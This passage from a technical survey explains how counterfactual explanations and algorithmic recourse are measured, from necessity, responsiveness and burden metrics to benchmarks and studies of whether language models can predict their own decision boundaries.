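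For sufficiency, all three features together can add 2.7, which is enough for every applicant. Without income, the other two add at most 1.5, so the applicant at −1.8 stays refused and the share falls from 1 to 2/3. Without years, income and debt can still add 1.8, which is just enough for all three applicants.

Calling a feature "necessary" can mislead, because changing a different feature may also work. The applicant at −0.4 could get approval by changing any one of the three features, so all three count as necessary. For the applicant at −1.8, no single change is enough, so this person adds nothing to any feature's necessity, although raising income and staying in the job together would work. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) therefore calculates both measures for sets of features, which captures such combinations. The drawback is that 20 features have 190 pairs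 and more than a million possible sets.

A feature's measured necessity also depends on how many counterfactuals are requested, because only distinct ones count. In LendingClub data, the most important feature was a loan grade with seven levels. Changing it alone nearly always altered the prediction when the researchers asked for one counterfactual, but its necessity fell quickly as they asked for more. Seven levels allow at most six different counterfactuals, so if eight are requested, the grade's necessity cannot exceed 0.75 for any model.

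### Responsiveness scores

Necessity with one counterfactual per person records whether any change to a feature would work. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure what share of the possible changes would:

responsiveness = allowed changes to the feature that bring the desired prediction / all allowed changes to it

In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or zero would get the application approved, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Nobody can change their age at will, so age scores 0.

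Suppose an applicant's income at our bank can rise by up to 12 thousand, in steps of 1 thousand. For the applicant at −0.4, nine of the 12 possible raises are large enough, so responsiveness is 0.75. For our applicant at −1.1, only raises of 11 and 12 thousand are large enough, so it is 0.17. Responsiveness therefore differs between these two applicants, while necessity was the same for both.

Cheon and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that a randomly chosen change succeeds. But people don't choose changes at random, and the score depends on how large a change is allowed. If our applicant could earn up to 24 thousand more, their responsiveness would rise to 0.58, but they would still need to earn at least 11 thousand more to succeed.

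For features with few possible values, a program can list every allowed change, including its known side effects on other features; for the rest, it draws a sample. In one experiment, Cheon and colleagues drew 500 changes per feature. If none of the 500 works, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of all allowed changes to that feature would.

When every feature scores 0, either the person has no recourse or they must change several features at once, as the applicant at −1.8 must. A positive score doesn't show which way or how far the feature must change. In credit data, Cheon and colleagues found a person who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66% but not at 55%. Another person had a monthly income of 4,100 and, if only their income changed, would have to earn at least 581 less to be approved.

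### Robustness and burden

Distances can be averaged too. Sharma and colleagues define two measures this way:

robustness score = mean distance from each input to its closest counterfactual

burden of a group = mean distance from each refused member to their closest counterfactual

The robustness score covers all inputs, approved and refused. A high score means someone who wants to fool the model has to change an input a lot. To compare scores across datasets, Sharma and colleagues divide the score by the typical distance between two inputs of the same class.

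For refused applicants, the same distance measures the effort they need to make, so a larger distance is worse for them. If a bank made its model more robust by moving the boundary away from everyone, its refused applicants would have further to go. *FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) trains neural networks with one loss term that increases the average distance to the boundary and another that reduces the difference in burden between groups.

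Suppose our three applicants are the only refused members of a group. Under L1 divided by MAD, and ignoring the limits on what they can change, their distances are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8, so the burden is 1.1. Now suppose the bank tightens its rules and also refuses three members it used to approve, each with a score of −0.1 and a distance of 0.1. Because these three are close to the boundary, the burden falls to 3.6 / 6 = 0.6. The stricter model therefore scores better on burden, although nobody is better off and three people have lost their loans.

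### What to report beside burden

A report of burden has to include the refusal rate. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the refused members' mean distance by the refusal rate. This is the same as giving approved members a distance of 0 and averaging over the whole group, which is how *FaiR-N* defines burden. If the group has ten members, the result rises from 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the harsher model no longer has the lower score.

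Neither version separates people who would have repaid from those who would not. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore also calculate the social burden:

social burden = mean distance of wrongly refused members × share of creditworthy members whom the model refuses

Suppose the seven members whom the bank first approved would all repay, and so would the applicant at −0.4. At first the bank refuses one of these eight creditworthy members, and the social burden is 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05. After the change it refuses four of the eight, whose mean distance is 0.175, and the social burden is 0.175 × 4/8 ≈ 0.09. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a similar measure that combines burden with the false negative rate. A lender can rarely calculate either measure exactly, because it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

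An average also doesn't show how the distances are spread. Suppose a second group has three refused members at −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, so its burden is also 1.1. A raise of 5 thousand would get one person approved in the first group and nobody in the second, but a raise of 12 thousand would get two approved in the first and all three in the second. *Fair Recourse for All* addresses this more directly with two measures. Equal effectiveness compares how well similar changes work for different groups, and equal choice of recourse compares how many working options each group has. *FACEGroup* adds that a group's burden can hide differences between its subgroups.

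Reporting only the gap between groups is risky because a model can close the gap by treating the better-off group worse. In an extreme case, Barrainkua and colleagues adjusted a model that predicted high income from census data so that it would recognise high earners equally often among men and women. On average, the gap fell to 0.00, but the rate was also 0.00 for both groups. They recommend also reporting the burden of the worst-off group. Their own training method gives more weight to wrongly refused people who are far from the boundary. In one comparison, it lowered the highest social burden of any racial group from 4.56 to 3.01 but widened the gap between groups from 0.03 to 0.85, so the method would have looked worse if only the gap had been reported.

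### One summary for a whole population

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, present a method called AReS that summarises what the members of a group would have to do, which burden doesn't show. The summary is a short list of rules. Each rule gives a subgroup, the present values of some features and the values that would bring approval. For example, a rule for our bank might be that applicants under 30 with a debt above 10 thousand should reduce it to 6 thousand.

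AReS looks for the list with the best weighted total of three quantities:

- the number of refused people for whom following the rules would fail, which should be low
- the number of refused people to whom some rule applies, which should be high
- the cost of the rules, which combines how hard each feature is to change with the size of the change

AReS can use experts' judgements of which of two features is harder to change, converting many such comparisons into a cost for each feature. In their experiments, however, Rawal and Lakkaraju generated these comparisons at random, so the low costs they report show that AReS can minimise a given set of costs, but not that people would find its rules easy to follow.

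A rule that prescribes the same change for everyone either misses people or asks too much of them. A raise of 11 thousand works for two of our three applicants. A raise of 18 thousand works for all three, but the applicant at −0.4 needs only 4. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, solve this by fixing only the direction of the change:

counterfactual for person i = original input + kᵢ × δ

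The direction δ is the same for the whole group, and kᵢ is the smallest multiple that gets person i the desired prediction. In its basic form, GLOBE-CE tries many directions at a fixed distance, keeps the one that works for the most people, and then finds each person's multiple. If the direction is "more income", the multiples are 4, 11 and 18 thousand. Everyone gets the desired prediction, at a mean distance of 1.1 instead of 1.8. If one direction can't work for everyone, GLOBE-CE can return several.

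In the *CEL* benchmark, GLOBE-CE's changes nearly always worked, while those from AReS worked in 17% of cases on census income data. Rawal and Lakkaraju had reported success rates from 40% to 100% for AReS on other datasets, so its performance seems to vary widely with the data and settings.

The mean distance can mislead without the coverage, the share of people for whom the summary works. If we capped raises at 11 thousand, the applicant at −1.8 would drop out of the average and the mean distance would fall from 1.1 to 0.75. The group would look better off only because the average left out the person who needed the largest change.

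### Tests on models with known behaviour

The best way to check a measure of how changing a feature affects predictions is to test it on a model whose workings the researcher already knows. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* uses a model with two features between 0 and 1, which predicts 1 if 0.45a + 0.1b is at least 0.5. For an input with a = b = 1, the total is 0.55, so a drop of just over 0.05 reverses the prediction. Reducing either a by 0.12 or b by 0.51 is enough.

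Both features have a necessity of 1 if we ask for one counterfactual, although the weight on a is 4.5 times the weight on b. If we treat 0 as the desired prediction and allow any value between 0 and 1, responsiveness is 0.89 for a and 0.5 for b. The change frequency depends on the search method. A method that returns only the closest counterfactual under L1 always changes a, while one that looks for two different options may change each feature once. All these results describe the model correctly, but readers need to know which measure produced each result to interpret it.

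Rawal and Lakkaraju planted a racial bias in a model and tested whether people could detect it from a summary. The model required members of one race to change twice as many features as others. Ninety percent of the participants who saw the AReS summary recognised that the model was biased, compared with two of the ten who saw averages of individual recommendations.

This test favoured AReS, because the biased model was a list of rules in the format that AReS produces. In a follow-up with 36 other people, the AReS group still detected the bias more often on a neural network (88.9% against 44.4%), but on a logistic regression the rate was 88.9% in both groups. All the models were biased, so the studies can't show how often a summary leads people to see a bias that doesn't exist. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can wrongly indicate bias, and recommend using it to decide where to investigate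 further.

Nobody knows the true distance to the boundary for large neural networks, so Sharma and colleagues compared their robustness score with CLEVER, an older score that requires access to a model's gradients. Both scores ranked three image classifiers in the same order. Two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six, and the confidence intervals for the bottom two models overlapped.

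### Changing the search, the distance or the data

A measure should also give similar results when someone repeats it with another reasonable method, but often it doesn't. Barrainkua and colleagues calculated the social burden of the worst-off racial group for the same type of classifier with three search methods, using L2 distance for all three and averaging over ten random splits of the data. The burden was 1.28 with the method of Wachter and colleagues, 4.56 with Growing Spheres and 6.25 with CCHVAE, which searches an autoencoder's codes.

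Part of the reason is that a search can miss the closest counterfactual, so it can only overestimate the shortest distance. A poor search therefore makes a model look more robust and more burdensome than it is. The lowest of several results is usually the best estimate of the shortest distance, unless that search failed for the people whose counterfactuals are furthest away and so left them out of the result. CCHVAE's higher figure isn't necessarily an error, because the method looks for realistic inputs, which tend to be further away.

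Such errors matter most when they affect one group more than another. Ley and colleagues illustrate how this can make a model appear biased or hide a real bias. Suppose two groups at our bank each consist of people at −1.1. If the search finds the income route for the first group but only the debt route for the second, their burdens will be 1.1 and 1.375. The second group's burden will appear 25% higher, even though the model treats both groups alike.

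Changing the distance function can have as large an effect. According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from the German research centre DFKI, the choice significantly affects results. For example, at the second bank, where incomes vary less, our applicant's distance is 1.375 instead of 1.1.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. When Barrainkua and colleagues adjusted the classifier to recognise high earners of different races equally often, the worst group's social burden with Growing Spheres averaged 4.96 across the ten splits, with a standard deviation of 3.49, so a single run could have given a very different figure. Repetition also matters for a test in *CERTIFAI* that searches for a counterfactual twice for each person, once with race fixed and once with race free to change. For one person, the distance to the counterfactual fell from 1.59 to 1.15 when race could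 change, which Sharma and colleagues take as evidence of unfairness. But the searches use a genetic algorithm that starts from random candidates, so they should be repeated before anyone relies on the difference.

### Comparing counterfactuals with SHAP

Many researchers check counterfactual-based measures of a feature's effect against feature attributions. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* compared how often each feature changed in counterfactuals from DiCE and from Wachter and colleagues' method with the feature's scores from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the original input. The comparison used 200 test cases from each of three datasets.

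All four methods largely agreed on the LendingClub data, where the loan grade dominated, but not on the German credit data, which has 20 features. There, the correlation between DiCE and either attribution method, SHAP or LIME, was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The two features that DiCE changed most often in 98% of the test cases ranked 13th and 18th under LIME. The two counterfactual methods also agreed less with each other than Wachter and colleagues' method did with SHAP and LIME, so there was no single counterfactual ranking to compare the attributions with.

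The study also measured the necessity of the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest. In the German data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, while the other 17 together reached almost 100%. This comparison is uneven because it sets single features against a large group. Still, lower-ranked features were generally less necessary, so the attributions did contain some information about which changes would work. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise found that many common explanation methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably.

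Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, compared SHAP with four counterfactual methods. In census data, the counterfactuals most often changed capital gains, which SHAP did not rank highly, and seldom changed working hours or education, which SHAP ranked highly. The comparison covered only two people per dataset, one typical and one unusual, so it can't show how common such disagreement is.

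SHAP and counterfactuals can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP measures how a feature's present value moves the prediction away from the average, whereas a counterfactual changes that value to something else. Someone with ordinary capital gains can have a SHAP value near zero for that feature, even if a much larger gain would reverse the prediction. SHAP may also give a high score to age, which a search for recourse isn't allowed to change. A search for diverse counterfactuals adds further disagreement because it deliberately looks for ones that change less influential features.

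Agreement is weak evidence for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues found that their change frequencies for a neural network diabetes model resembled the feature importances from XGBoost, a tree-based method. The two sets of numbers described different models trained on the same data.

Disagreement does reveal a fault when someone uses an attribution for a purpose it doesn't serve. Cheon and colleagues tested the common practice of telling rejected loan applicants which features had the highest SHAP scores, listing up to four. For a logistic regression trained on home-equity credit data, 77.3% of these explanations contained no feature that could bring approval if changed by itself.

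Much of this was unavoidable for any method that lists single features, because 22.2% of the refused borrowers had no recourse at all and 36.8% needed to change several features together. For about 55% of the remaining 41.0%, SHAP included at least one feature that would work. Removing features that nobody can change raised the share of all explanations with a useful feature only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

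## Counterfactuals for language models

A counterfactual for a film review changes words instead of the numerical features of a loan application, so researchers can't divide each change by its median absolute deviation (MAD). Martens and Provost, who began this line of research with documents, only deleted words, which often leaves text that no one would write. Later methods also replace and insert words, so researchers need other ways to measure distance and plausibility.

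### Distance and fluency

One common measure counts edits. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, calculate

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

where the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Another measure compares meanings. An encoder, a model trained for this purpose, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

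Counting edits can be misleading. If we count in words, "the food was good" has a closeness of 0.8 to "the food was not good" but 0 to "we enjoyed our meal", which means nearly the same thing.

For text, plausibility largely means fluency, though a fluent text can still describe something impossible. Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which is higher when the words are less probable under a language model. A perplexity of 40 means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as a choice among 40 equally likely words.

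In practice, nobody can prove that a text counterfactual makes the smallest possible change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about a million versions with one word replaced and about 475 billion with two replaced. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore claim only that their counterfactuals preserve most of the original text.

### Editing and re-testing

Language models are good at writing fluent edits, but the edits often fail to change the prediction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present a method called iFlip that keeps trying:

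1. A language model rewrites the text, aiming for a given label.
2. The program runs the classifier on the new text and stops if it gets that label.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words that SHAP or a similar method ranks highly, or a written critique. Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. The language models that wrote the edits date from 2024 and 2025, but the classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, much smaller models from 2018 and 2019.

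On average, iFlip's validity was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of three earlier methods, and its similarity to the original was 4.95% lower. The drop in similarity was larger on news articles. When the language model Qwen3-32B wrote the edits, a single direct request changed the label in 16% of cases and iFlip with written critiques changed it in 73%, but similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.54.

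Much of the gain seems to come from retrying, regardless of the feedback. With a smaller language model, OLMo2-7B, retrying without feedback reached a validity of 74% on news articles, about the same as with written critiques. When the feedback pointed the model to randomly chosen words, validity was 79%. Stopping at the first success also matters, because further edits sometimes changed the label back.

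The same approach works when the model being explained is a large language model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system in which one model edits a prompt, collects new responses from the model under study and compares how often a behaviour occurs. CHIVE needs many responses because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an edit changes the rate of a behaviour instead of a single prediction.

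In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a model from 2025, misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number the function could return. The model made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A full investigation consists of 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

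### Human-written edits in CEBaB

An automatic edit may change more than it should. If a language model makes the food in a restaurant review sound worse and also makes the tone angrier, nobody can tell which change affected the prediction. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore had people write the edits for *CEBaB*. They asked online workers to rewrite each of 2,299 restaurant reviews as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else the same. The resulting 15,089 texts include the originals, and five workers rated each one.

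In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter gets four stars out of five. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, while making the waiter friendly raises it to five.

For a classifier that predicts the rating, the effect of a concept such as food is

effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

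An explanation method estimates this effect without access to the edited review. Its error is the distance between the estimate and the actual effect. For example, if the predicted rating falls from 4.1 to 2.3 stars, the effect is −1.8, and a method that estimates −1.0 has an error of 0.8. Abraham and colleagues used the classifier's scores for all five ratings instead of a single number and averaged the errors over many pairs.

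Most of the methods tested could not beat a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of good and bad aspects and uses the classifier's output for that review. The methods included ConceptSHAP, which extends SHAP from input features to concepts. The methods and classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, but the design is still useful because it compares explanations with measured effects instead of with one another.

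### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

People can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The reply is fluent and takes only one request. But the model is not normally run on the changed input before it replies, so its reply is a prediction of its own behaviour and may be wrong.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such replies on seven models from 2024 and early 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. To measure distances exactly, they used small tables of data and wrote each row out as text. The models had to predict:

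- whether a person earned more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 possible inputs)
- whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs)
- whether a patient had heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs)

Each model first gave a prediction for every possible input, which showed the researchers its whole decision boundary. They then asked it to revise each input so that its answer would have been the opposite. Because they already had its answers to all the inputs, they could look up whether the revision worked and which valid revision was closest. They define

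excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the closest valid counterfactual

with both distances measured from the original input. They use Gower distance, so an excess distance of 1 would be the full span of the data, and average over valid counterfactuals only.

For example, a model might price a house with 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor below $1.5 million. The closest valid change might be to increase the area to 4,000 square feet, a distance of 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.75 and the excess distance is 0.70. When asked to raise a house's price above the threshold, o3 proposed this largest house 46% of the time.

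| Task | Average validity, no further instruction | Average validity, smallest change requested | o3's excess distance, no further instruction | o3's excess distance, smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Without further instruction, o3's counterfactuals were always valid but went far past the boundary. The user learns little from such an explanation, since almost any model would predict a higher price for the largest possible house. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually stopped before reaching the boundary. Even for o3, only 32% to 50% of the counterfactuals were then valid. The low excess distances for o3 in the last column cover only these valid counterfactuals, which were often for inputs already close to the boundary.

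The models found the closest counterfactual in 3% of cases without further instruction and in 15% when asked for it. No model exceeded 32% on any task. A program that tried every possible input would always have found the closest counterfactual.

### Possible causes of the errors

Mayne and colleagues checked whether their set-up was to blame. Most of these checks used Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Wording:** they tried 20 versions of each request, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and close to the original.
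- **Distance function:** under four different distances, validity was 100% without further instruction and between 12% and 15% when they asked for the smallest change.
- **Randomness:** letting the models' answers vary more made little difference.
- **Consistency:** they reworded the income question 50 times. The model's predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

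They also tested whether the models could calculate Gower distance by asking them to pick the closest of four houses. The models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, so mistakes in calculating distance may explain some of their errors. But o3 was right in all 1,000 trials, so its failures must have another cause.

A more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers well. In 30 samples of reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answers. The model wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answer to at least five candidates raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

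Models do better on ordinary text. Kalyvas and colleagues prompted ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own predictions would change. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits also stayed close to the originals, but nobody knows how much smaller a valid edit could have been. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review is an easy way to change the prediction, and it doesn't require knowing where the decision boundary is.

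The prompt also matters. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the important words before editing, the edits more closely matched the evidence human annotators had marked but changed the prediction less often. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to people while describing the model less accurately.

### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether reading an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. It is a less demanding test because the explanation doesn't have to state where the decision boundary lies.

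Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then predicted the first model's answer to a related question, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers define Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) as

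NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 0 means the explanations don't change accuracy, and a negative NSG means they lower it.

The test used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair described real records that differed in at most two features. With five predictors, the average gain in accuracy ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

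No explanation could have brought NSG to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Qwen3-32B reached 35.6%, and the researchers estimate that its highest possible NSG was 77.8%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

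The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 models). They interpret this drop as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. If so, that knowledge adds little, since another model's explanation was almost as useful.

People may benefit less than these predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions before and after reading its explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous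 jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Language models in the same role gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. These gains are hard to compare with the human result because the models could decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, worse than guessing, so some of its gain probably came from answering more often. The models being explained are also old, dating from 2022 to 2024.

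### How both findings can be true

An explanation can help people predict most of a model's answers even if it gives the wrong decision boundary. Suppose our loan model were a language model that gave the applicant this explanation: "I refused because your debt is too high, and I would have approved you with a debt of 9 thousand." The true debt limit for this applicant is 6.5 thousand. With a debt of 9 thousand, the score is −0.5 and the bank refuses again.

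Suppose someone uses this explanation to predict the decision for debts from 0 to 20 thousand, in steps of one thousand, with income and years in the job unchanged. They will be wrong only at 7, 8 and 9 thousand, so they get 18 of 21 cases right. Without the explanation, they might predict a refusal every time and get 14 right. The NSG is (18 − 14) / (21 − 14) = 57%, higher than for any of the 18 models, even though the counterfactual is invalid.

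The two tests measure different things because simulatability averages over many inputs, most of which may be far from the decision boundary, while the smallest counterfactual depends on the boundary's exact position. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, similarly distinguishes explaining a current decision from understanding how the decision boundary changes. For our applicant, knowing that debt matters is useful, but acting on the figure of 9 thousand would be a serious mistake.

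### Tests on models released in 2026

The seven models in the boundary study are now old, but newer ones also mispredict their own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 a simple sum about two people's weights, whose correct answer was 623. They added a false note that one person's recorded weight was a pound lower than the problem implied. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini in all 10 and Claude in 3. When the researchers asked each model separately whether the note would change its answer, all three predicted that it would not.

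Zeng and colleagues also tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one, the model had to write an edit that would change its answer, and a program tested the edit. They subtracted from each score the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall pattern of the model's behaviour, such as always predicting the most common outcome. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025, had the best average, 0.147. If the simple rule already scores 0.8, even a perfect model can gain only 0.2, so this result is slightly better than it looks.

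In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, then compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. The models' predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The most advanced models showed no detectable improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

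Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change each model's own behaviour. On new prompts, both models improved substantially and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which made the same predictions from the transcript alone. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They found no sign of the special self-knowledge that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports.

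None of these 2026 tests measured excess distance, so it is unclear how far the newest models overshoot or fall short of their own boundaries. A user can check whether a counterfactual is valid by running the edited prompt several times in a new conversation.

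## Scoring methods on benchmarks and against human ratings

A paper that introduces a counterfactual method usually reports that it does better than older methods on a few scores. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) points out that developers often design a method around particular scores, that some scores conflict, and that there are no clear guidelines on which to use beyond checking validity. Benchmarks solve part of this problem by running many methods under the same conditions. Finding out whether a better score means a better explanation for people still requires studies with people.

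### Conditions for a fair comparison

A counterfactual depends on the model, so results from different models aren't comparable. Using L1 distance with each feature's change divided by its MAD, our applicant's closest counterfactual is 1.10 away under the bank's original model (11 thousand more income) but 0.92 away under its equally accurate second model (3.67 thousand less debt). A method tested only on the second model would therefore score better than one tested only on the first, even if both searched equally well.

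Constraints matter in the same way. Under the original model, a method that isn't allowed to change income can do no better than 1.375. A fair comparison therefore keeps all of these the same for every method:

- the data and their split into training and test cases
- the preparation of the data, including units and the coding of categories
- the trained model
- the features that may change, and by how much
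- the distance function and the other scores

Many programs turn a feature with three categories into three columns of zeros and ones, so changing the category alters two columns. One study may count this as one change and another as two, a difference that is easy to overlook.

CARLA, a Python library that Pawelczyk and colleagues released in 2021, was an early and widely used benchmark. It combined methods, datasets and scores, but according to *CEL* it didn't standardize the models, data preparation or constraints. Ahmed and colleagues say its design also makes it hard to add new scores or types of model.

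### Averages that leave out failures

Distance, sparsity and plausibility scores are usually averages over only the cases in which a method succeeded. As with summaries for a whole group, this makes a method that fails on hard cases look better than it is. Suppose two methods are tested on the three refused applicants from earlier, whose closest counterfactuals are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 away. Method A finds all three, so its mean distance is 1.1. Method B finds nothing for the third applicant, and its counterfactuals for the other two are 20% further away than necessary, at 0.48 and 1.32. Its mean distance is 0.90, which is better than A's even though B did worse for every applicant.

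A method can score well on distance even if it rarely finds a valid counterfactual. When Ahmed and colleagues tested 22 methods on a linear model, a method called Gravitational had the lowest mean distance on one dataset, 0.119, but had found a valid counterfactual for only 5 of 50 people.

The simplest safeguard is to report the success rate beside every average. Researchers can also compare two methods on only the cases that both solved, where method A's mean is 0.75 and method B's is still 0.90. This comparison works less well with many methods, because the cases they all solve may be few and easy.

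The share of successes can also be misleading if it leaves out requests that got no answer. Suppose a bank requests 100 counterfactuals and a method returns 60, of which 57 produce the desired prediction. The method's validity is 95% of those returned but 57% of those requested. Some papers separately report coverage, the share of requests that get any answer.

### Recourse Bench: 27 methods

Ahmed and colleagues released Recourse Bench in June 2026. It covers 27 methods, four main datasets and four types of model, which give about 200 workable combinations. For each combination, they randomly sampled up to 50 test cases with an unfavourable prediction. Samples of this size can reveal large differences between methods but not small ones. If a method succeeds in 40 of 50 cases, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

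They first checked whether their versions of the methods matched the original papers. The original code and data were available for 18 of the 27 methods. A result passed if it was within 15% of the published figure. Across the logs for 15 methods, 517 of 725 figures passed in total. All 32 figures passed for CFVAE, which uses an autoencoder to generate counterfactuals that respect causal constraints, but only 36 of 72 did for ROAR, which adds a safety margin for retraining. For the other 12 methods, including DiCE, FACE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, they checked only that the method behaved roughly as described, often on a small artificial example.

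A method that reproduces the results in its original paper can still fail on a different type of model. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, CFVAE's validity was 1.00 on a linear model but 0.38 on a neural network. LARR, a method designed to withstand changes to the model, fell from 1.00 to 0.00, and Wachter and colleagues' method fell from 1.00 to 0.74. DiCE and Growing Spheres stayed at 1.00.

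Ahmed and colleagues did not reproduce the 0.38 figure when they repeated the COMPAS test with four different random samples. CFVAE's validity on the neural network averaged 0.77, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Random sampling can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so something else probably differed between the runs. DiCE's mean distance on the same network also rose, from 0.44 to 1.33. The researchers conclude that their results are stable, but this is true only within the repeated runs.

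On COMPAS, the counterfactuals from ROAR and another robust method, RBR, were not sparse, as both methods changed all seven columns of the data for every person they helped. Ahmed and colleagues consider such advice overwhelming. It may also break the benchmark's rules, since the seven columns seem to include age group, race and sex, which are supposed to stay fixed.

The methods behave differently for a neural network on Credit, a dataset about loan defaults. CoGS looks for sparse counterfactuals that tolerate small disturbances.

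| Method | Validity | Columns changed (of 20) | L2 distance | Mean distance to 5 nearest training cases | Seconds for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.70 | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 5.6 |
| FACE | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| ROAR | 1.00 | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 61 |
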